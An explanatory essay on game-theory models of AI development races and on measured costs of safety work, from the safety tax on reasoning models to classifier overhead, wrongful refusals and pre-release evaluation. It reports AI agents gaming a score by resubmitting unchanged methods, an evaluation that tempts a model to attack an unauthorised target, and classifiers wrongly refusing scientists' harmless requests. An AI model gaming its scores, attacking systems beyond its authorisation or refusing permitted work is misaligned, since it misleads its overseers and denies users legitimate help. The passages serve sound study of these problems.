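Each company does better by releasing its product untested, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited for a test that would have given them all the information they needed. Neither company trusts its product, but one that followed Huang's rule and held back alone would lose $2 billion.

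Competition can also lead companies to release too little. If their models are similar and laboratory tests reveal little, each company may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the companies go from releasing too early to releasing too little as the probability of danger rises. When danger is more likely still, neither company releases in the first period, which is also what they would choose jointly.

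The early-release result depends on the first-mover advantage. If the later profit at stake in the table were $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion, both companies would wait. People disagree about how large the advantage is in AI. Choi and colleagues point to user data that improves the product, models that help build their successors, and the difficulty of switching once an agent has learned a customer's habits. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant and that rivals quickly copy a leader's discoveries.

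### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

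Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* when a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters, and when it is large, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that every team has chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

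- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se*, because the difference *e* only matters if the AI succeeds. The gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
- The risk of disaster rises by *ε*, but only if this team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The cost is therefore *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

unless *µ* is at least *en*, in which case they choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. A team's own precautions only matter when it wins, and with five teams that is one time in five.

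Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. It takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, choosing *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1.5.

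| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having information increases the risk compared with having none, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. At lower enmity, though, the risk can be lower when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams take full precautions in this version of the model.

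These results come from a race in which every team chooses once and can't react to the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps this model but lets companies commit beforehand to give away part of any enormous profits, so that winning is worth less. The paper reports that if the companies commit before any of them has a clear lead, there is often a version of the clause that increases safety without reducing their expected payoffs. In theory, it can guarantee full safety. It remains difficult to make each company want to join whoever else has joined, and to convince each that the others will keep their word when the money arrives.

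### More companies, and racing at a loss

In Armstrong's model, a team can only gain speed by dropping precautions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

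Their first result is that when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The mechanism is probably similar to the one in Armstrong's model, since safety spending only improves a company's own AGI and a company with many rivals seldom gets to build it.

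They also find that a company expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose AGI is worth $10 billion to whoever builds it first, and a catastrophe would cost every company $40 billion whether or not it took part. If one company develops AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so the company expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −$5 billion and would rather nobody built AGI. If a rival is already racing, a company that stays out expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = $12 billion. Joining gives it a 50% chance of building AGI first but raises the chance of catastrophe to 35%, for an expected result of 0.5 × 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 40 = −$10.75 billion. Joining is the smaller loss, so, as Dziuda explained it,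 "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The rival faces the same choice, so both race and expect to lose $10.75 billion each, though they would have lost nothing if both had stayed out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff whatever that player does, so it cancels out when the player decides how fast to go. In the example above, most of the $40 billion cancels, but the company adds five percentage points of danger by joining. That extra danger costs it $2 billion, less than the expected prize of $3.25 billion. If a catastrophe cost each company $70 billion, the extra danger would cost $3.5 billion and the company would stay out. The catastrophe therefore cancels out completely only if a company's own entry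 makes the race no more dangerous. A penalty that falls only on the company that caused the harm doesn't cancel out either, so liability law can be useful in a race, up to the limit of what the company can pay.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies. The researchers see more promise in having fewer competitors and giving each more support, and they also see merit in a public project that puts safety first.

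In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines which levels can last. A plausible reason for the difference is that a player in a larger field is less likely to win and so gives up less by easing off. Merging five laboratories into two would make the race safer in the 2026 model but might make it more reckless in the 2025 one. The same economist obtained both results a year apart, which is a good reason not to base merger policy on either.

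### Stopping only if the rival stops

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that racers overestimate the prize, underestimate the risks and make their opponents more likely to race.

In the $40 billion example, each company would stay out if it were confident that its rival would too, so the example is not a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, think this lack of confidence is the relevant problem when the risk is high compared with the profit from further development. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable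 agreement would be very hard to get.

In one model, two companies keep developing until they stop for good. Development creates the danger, and a company that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a certain point. A company that stops there knows its rival will stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

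This reasoning is weaker when companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long, they may end up in an equilibrium where both race forever and disaster is certain. If the delay is fairly short, the companies do eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first. The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible, and a moderate improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because it encourages each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

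*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and resume, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced company goes above it. Suppose two evenly matched companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced at full speed, and the threshold rises at half their full speed. Staying at the threshold then reduces their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. If the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk of more than 10% a year of losing everything, both companies do better by pacing together.

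That is what the companies would choose jointly, but they may not get there when each decides separately. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Because no government takes part, this result is more favorable to voluntary restraint than most in the literature. It requires companies that fear the disaster for their own sake and can see their rivals' progress. If companies can hide a new capability until release, cheating becomes more attractive because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

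Transparency therefore makes Armstrong's race more dangerous and usually makes Fudenberg and Koh's less dangerous. In the first model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their only choice, and the leader is more tempted to cut corners when the contest is close. In the second, companies can see what their rivals do and respond. It would seem more useful for an outside evaluator to report that a laboratory has paused than to report exactly how far ahead it is, at least if the evaluator can report the pause without revealing the lead.

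Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

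The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

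The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices after both players had played safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. The participants were also playing for themselves, without a board, a safety team or a legal department. Still, the imitation effect fits the theory that companies stop if they see others stopping, and it suggests that if one company visibly broke an agreement, others could follow.

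### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. It models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

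Gan separates two causes of going too fast. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, and laboratories compete for commercial leadership. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by 0.083, where 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. A laboratory with no contest to win would accept a delay for a reduction as small as 0.0075, so the contest must explain the difference. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share falls to 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%, and the contest's share is smaller still if he removes the other cause first.

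The size of the contest effect comes from how Gan calibrated the model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories would spend half their computing on research. He describes the numbers as illustrative. He shows that if laboratories race at this speed towards this much danger, ordinary impatience and shared risk are not enough to explain it. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the speed he started from, so the calibration is little help to anyone who thinks the danger is smaller than that.

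The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. In Gan's baseline, each month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger, and half of that learning needs no dedicated computing. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2022 race model by Stafford and colleagues in which waiting also allows more learning. Without learning, slowing down could increase the danger, because dangerous systems would be around for longer. Castro argues that more capable AI gives safety researchers better tools. If most safety knowledge came from working with stronger models rather than from the passing of time, delay would improve safety less than Gan calculates.

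Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and he notes that under other ways of dividing the prize, their response might not reinforce restraint at all. His model also finds that an audit doesn't slow the race if each laboratory remains free to choose its research speed. He puts the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 in this category.

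Open publication does better because if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. In Gan's model, the laboratories would then slow to the coordinated pace on their own. The argument in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks quickly supports this, since a leader whose discoveries spread within weeks has less reason to race. Gan warns that real open releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and leave much research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

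### When a rule helps, and when cheaper safety doesn't

A safety rule can leave the companies themselves better or worse off. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and several co-authors, presents a model for distinguishing these cases. The experiment above derives from this model. Companies must complete a number of development steps and can follow or ignore safety precautions at each one. Ignoring them raises a company's speed from 1 to *s*. It also creates a chance of a setback that grows with the number of precautions the winner has skipped, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains.

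Take a simplified version with two companies, *s* = 1.5 and a prize so large that income along the way doesn't matter. Let *p* be the chance that a company which always skips precautions loses everything, and count winnings per unit of time, so that a faster win is worth more. Two careful companies get ½ each. Two careless companies get 1.5(1 − *p*)/2 each. A careless company facing a careful one gets 1.5(1 − *p*), and the careful one gets nothing. There are then three ranges:

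- If *p* is below 1/3, both companies do better when both are careless. A rule requiring care would cost them money.
- If *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, both would prefer that both were careful, but each gains by cheating. An enforced rule makes both better off.
- If *p* is above 2/3, a careful company has no reason to cheat as long as its rival is careful. A voluntary commitment could be enough, provided that each believes the other.

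In this model, the setback hurts only the careless company. If it could also hurt outsiders, society might want a rule when *p* is below 1/3, even though the rule would make the companies poorer.

Safety advances may not reduce risk in every range, because companies may use them to go faster. Suppose two companies choose speeds *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, and each one's share of a prize equals its share of the total speed. The chance of avoiding disaster is *e*<sup>−*r*(*v*<sub>1</sub>+*v*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *r* is the danger per unit of speed. Each company's best choice, if the other does the same, is *v* = 1/(2*r*). Their total speed is then 1/*r*, so the total danger is *r* × 1/*r* = 1 and the probability of disaster is 63%, whatever the value of *r*. A discovery that halves the danger per unit of speed makes both companies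 go twice as fast and leaves the risk unchanged.

This depends on companies being able to speed up. Suppose *r* is 0.25 and the companies would like to go at speed 2, but shortages of chips and researchers limit each of them to a speed of 1. The risk is then 39%. Halving *r* lowers it to 22%, because the companies are already going as fast as they can. Better safety techniques therefore help most when something other than fear of disaster limits companies' speed.

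*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains a milder form of the same problem. Faster safety progress encourages laboratories to pace themselves, but a lower hazard encourages them to race. Gan finds that requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the racing risk from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common rule on speed.

### If safety makes the product better

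Zuckerberg's prediction that a laboratory which neglects alignment will fall behind contradicts the assumption in most of these models that safety slows development. Armstrong's model is easy to adjust for this by making the score *c* − *ks*, where *k* is how much full safety slows a team. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the equilibrium becomes *s* = *µ*/(*ken*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, enmity 1 and *µ* = 1.5, the risk of disaster is 70% when *k* is 1, 40% when *k* is 0.5 and zero once *k* falls to 0.3. The race can therefore become safe even if safety still slows teams somewhat. If safety improves performance, *k* is negative and every team chooses full safety. Zuckerberg's conclusion follows if his premise holds for all safety work.

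Competition is likely to encourage only the kinds of safety that customers pay for. A laboratory under competitive pressure will do plenty of that work and as little as it can of the rest, so it could spend more on alignment than ever before and still neglect other kinds of safety.

A company can profit from alignment work and still release too early. Suppose the company that could lose at most $50 billion can do alignment work that raises its gain from an early release from $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6%. It will do the work without being told to, as Zuckerberg would expect. Its expected loss falls to $0.3 billion, so it is keener to release early than before. But society's expected loss is $1.2 billion, which is $0.3 billion more than the company gains. Unless customers gain more than that difference, the early release does more harm than good.

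## What safety measures cost in capability, computing and usefulness

Armstrong's race can be deadly or harmless depending on *k*, the amount by which full safety slows a team. Experiments have measured several things that contribute to *k*, though not *k* itself. A safety measure can make a model worse at other tasks, make it refuse harmless requests, use extra computing, or take up researchers' time.

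A company can often choose which of these drawbacks to accept. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests risks damaging its other abilities. Screening conversations with a separate program leaves the model unchanged, but the company pays for more computing and the program wrongly blocks some customers' requests.

### Lost benchmark performance

The usual way to measure lost capability is to run the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on a model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, defines the change as

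*Δ* = *J*(after) − *J*(before)

where *J* is the model's score on reasoning tests. If *Δ* is negative, the size of the drop is the "safety tax", and otherwise the tax is zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to the question that experiments are supposed to settle.

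The early evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own, then trained GPT-3 on the results. The new model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a sentence-completion test and translation from French. When the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the process, InstructGPT improved on all four, beating GPT-3 at sentence completion but still lagging on the others.

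Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

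This is good evidence that alignment work can improve a product, as Zuckerberg argued. But the raters mainly liked that the model did what they asked. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, and when users told it to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues improved the kind of safety that customers pay for, and left the problem of getting the model to refuse harmful requests to later work.

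Researchers have since found much larger losses in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained three open 32-billion-parameter models, each on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. It compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal contains a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The study then tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

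| Model | Safety training | Correct on GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
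| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

The researchers also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left it worse at reasoning than the ordinary model its makers had started from, which averaged 40.8%. Reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% in that ordinary model to 60.4%, so much of the safety training went into repairing damage from capability training.

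Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety second, but their results vary too much to establish that. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA, although it also gained little safety. LIMO32B's result wasn't a trade-off, because the model lost eight points and also became very slightly more harmful.

The researchers suspected that SafeChain harmed DeepSeek32B's reasoning so little because another DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) pursued this idea with a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Ordinary safety training cut its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the method. Changing the training data raised accuracy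 to 48.7% in one case and 42.3% in another. This recovered much of the loss but left the model at least nine points below its original accuracy.

Other methods have also reduced the loss without eliminating it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* highlights model merging, which combines several trained models into one, and finds that a slight loss remains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, adding synthetic documents to the text from which a model first learns, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement and does little damage.

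The large losses are probably a poor guide to what frontier companies give up. The experiments trained a finished model on a small, narrow set of examples, whereas DeepSeek reports training R1 for harmlessness and reasoning in the same stage. Some of the safety gains are also questionable. One of the "harmful" questions in *Safety Tax* asks for a Spanish swear word, and a model that refuses it may be less useful without being any safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, finds that studies of the alignment tax measure different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

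### Extra computing

Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first prototype needed a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor added roughly 1%.

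Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain the saving in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system screens every conversation with a check that takes very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more computing. The researchers also moved to newer classifier models and ran them more efficiently. The new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. At that ratio, the original 23.7% overhead would fall to 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure. They report that the new system also withstood attacks better than the previous one.

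To see how these percentages could affect a company's speed, suppose a company has 100 units of computing, each costing $100 million a year. It uses 50 units to answer customers and 50 to train its next model over six months.

- At 23.7% overhead, screening every conversation takes 11.85 more units. They cost about $1.2 billion a year if the company can buy them. If chips are scarce and it has to take them from training, the six-month run takes nearly eight months.
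- At 1% overhead, screening takes half a unit. That costs $50 million a year or delays the next model by about two days.

A fall this large can change what a company will do voluntarily. For the earlier company, which could lose at most $50 billion, halving the chance of disaster was worth $0.25 billion, while for society it was worth $1 billion. If a year of screening halved that chance, it would be too expensive even for society at $1.2 billion, but at $50 million the company would pay for it without a law. Huang can reasonably cite the classifiers as a case where engineers removed most of the conflict between speed and safety.

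The 1% figure covers only one kind of safeguard. Customers rarely want to discuss nerve agents with Claude, so a first check that uses little computing can clear nearly every conversation. Screening for cyberattacks might take more computing, because ordinary programming looks much more like hacking than ordinary conversation looks like weapons design.

### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations and estimated that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 system had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop.

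That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different models and one is a noisy estimate from a small sample. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of the two generations of classifier, the refusal rate on real traffic falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower.

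Developers can save computing by accepting more refusals. An intermediate version of the system refused only 0.036% of requests but needed about eight times as much computing as the final one. Anthropic's engineers accepted slightly more refusals to save that computing, which seems sensible when both refusal rates are so low.

The average could still hide a serious problem for a few users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check that used less computing flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biologists and chemists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, Claude would refuse 5% of their requests. These refusals would hardly affect an AI company's revenue, but they might hinder a laboratory working on vaccines.

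Wrongful refusals from safety training are harder to judge because many experiments don't count them. *Safety Tax*, for example, measured reasoning accuracy and harmful answers. A model that refused every chemistry question could get an excellent score for avoiding harmful answers, and a mathematics test would not reveal the refusals.

### Researcher time

A new safety method requires computing, but someone also has to think of it, run the experiments and check that it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do much of this work for ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to attempts to get forbidden answers.

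For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. They knew which benchmarks would score their methods but could not see the questions, and they did not know that the researchers had reserved another benchmark for a final check.

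The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method beat the untreated model on the reserved benchmark, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check would catch a collapse like the one DirectRefusal caused, but it could miss a small loss. If a model scored 70% on a test of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so a method that lowered the score by three points would pass.

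For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score, which suggests that even experienced people can easily improve safety in ways that reduce capability.

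Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The difference in total cost is smaller than those rates suggest, because five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, against up to $1,200 for one person's eight-hour idea. The $4 rate also excludes the cost of time on graphics processors, and the agents needed far more of it because they tested roughly 150 methods per fault rather than one idea. The comparison was also uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and refine what the agents find.

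In a test closer to what a frontier company would want, they had Claude Sonnet 5, the slightly less capable model, spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training needed only about 2,400 examples, while published projects have used hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's full training presumably also deals with problems outside these ten, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of an agent's work can replace most of it.

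Castro argued that more capable AI would give safety researchers better tools, and this experiment is the kind of evidence that would support his forecast. It also helps explain why safety might still fall behind. Chen and colleagues could score a method quickly because each fault had a benchmark and showed up in short tests. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Capability researchers usually get feedback more easily, so automation could speed up their work more.

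Checking the agents' work adds to the cost. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They excluded these attempts, and none became a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses more on honest mistakes. It argues that neither people nor agents can reliably spot errors in some important alignment research tasks, so an automated programme could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe. For such tasks, cheap agents would reduce the cost of producing research but not the cost of establishing whether it is right.

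### Do the safety scores measure safety?

All these measures give up some capability, computing power or usefulness to improve a safety score. If that score mostly reflects how capable a model is, a company can raise it by training a more capable model and appear to have improved safety without giving anything up. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this could happen. They combined a range of ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. A correlation of 100% would mean that both ranked the models in the same order, and 0% would mean no relationship.

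Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 82% for a test of ethical knowledge, and 79% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences. The MT-Bench result matters for interpreting InstructGPT's popularity, because if people prefer more capable models, much of the alignment work that pleases customers is close to capability work.

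Other scores got worse as models became more capable. The correlation with capability was −67% for resisting sycophancy and −88% for *lacking* knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. More capable models also tended to be slightly worse at resisting attempts to get forbidden answers. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will not disappear as models improve.

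Their finding does not undermine the before-and-after experiments, which compare a model with itself. Chen and colleagues, for instance, reduced sycophancy while holding the model's size fixed and checking its general abilities, so the improvement is unlikely to come from greater capability. The finding is a bigger problem for the argument that AI is becoming safer because each new model gets better safety scores. How reliably those scores predict behaviour after release is a separate question.

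Newer studies show a less consistent relationship between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found a correlation of −0.45 in its original 21 models but +0.07 in 19 newer ones. The average correlation within each company's models was near zero. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer at operating a computer through long tasks, though capability alone was not enough to make them safe. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) found that capability had little to do with whether models used dangerous tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked highly for general ability, but Gemini was among the models most likely to use such tools and Claude was much less likely to.

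This pattern supports the claim that speed and safety are compatible, since a company can evidently make a model that is both capable and comparatively safe. It also means that buyers and regulators can't infer safety from capability. Comparing different companies' models doesn't show what it took to make some of them safer, because the models also differ in data, size and training.

### Which costs are small, and which nobody has measured

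Screening for weapons-related requests took substantial computing in 2025 and now takes little. The classifiers that do this screening wrongly refuse few requests on average, and somewhat fewer than before. For faults that already have good benchmarks, proposing a fix probably takes fewer resources than it used to. The evidence is least settled on lost capability. Careful safety training can keep the loss small, but crude training can destroy nearly half of a model's reasoning accuracy, and the studies do not establish where frontier companies fall between the two.

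Researchers could measure how much safety work reduces a model's capability by comparing a released frontier model with the version its company would have released without any safety work. Anthropic had something close to this in its two versions of Opus 4.8, but Chen and colleagues used them to compare alignment scores, not to measure how much the alignment training had reduced capability. Anthropic staff also worked on the automated-research study and the classifier studies. They had access to models and traffic that outsiders lack, but their company benefits if its safeguards appear to have only small drawbacks, so independent measurements would be valuable.

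Containment is a bigger omission because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment. None of these experiments measures what developers lose by isolating agents properly, monitoring them for days, or delaying a launch until an outside evaluator has finished. They also don't measure what a company loses by pausing all its development, which could be far more than it loses from any single safeguard.

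The figures also apply only to existing methods and the level of safety they reach. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still gave harmful answers to 31% of the test questions, and a company that wanted 0.1% might have to give up much more capability or computing for the remaining improvement than for the first. Amodei's concern is partly about future models that will need methods nobody has invented. Making those models safe would mainly require time to find a method that works, and a company could not avoid the wait by spending another 1% on computing.

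## What testing before release can and cannot show

A company can follow Huang's release rule only if it can tell whether a product deserves its trust. Companies judge this for frontier models mainly by evaluating them before release, and they usually publish the results in a document called a system card.

### The steps of an evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that the company released in September 2026. The steps overlap in practice, but they run roughly like this:

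1. Capability tests measure whether the model can do dangerous things. Astra answered 322 questions about problems in virology experiments and got 56% right. OpenAI's warning level was 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Results like this determine which safeguards the company's own rules require.
2. Behaviour tests measure what the model does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target that the task did not authorise it to attack.
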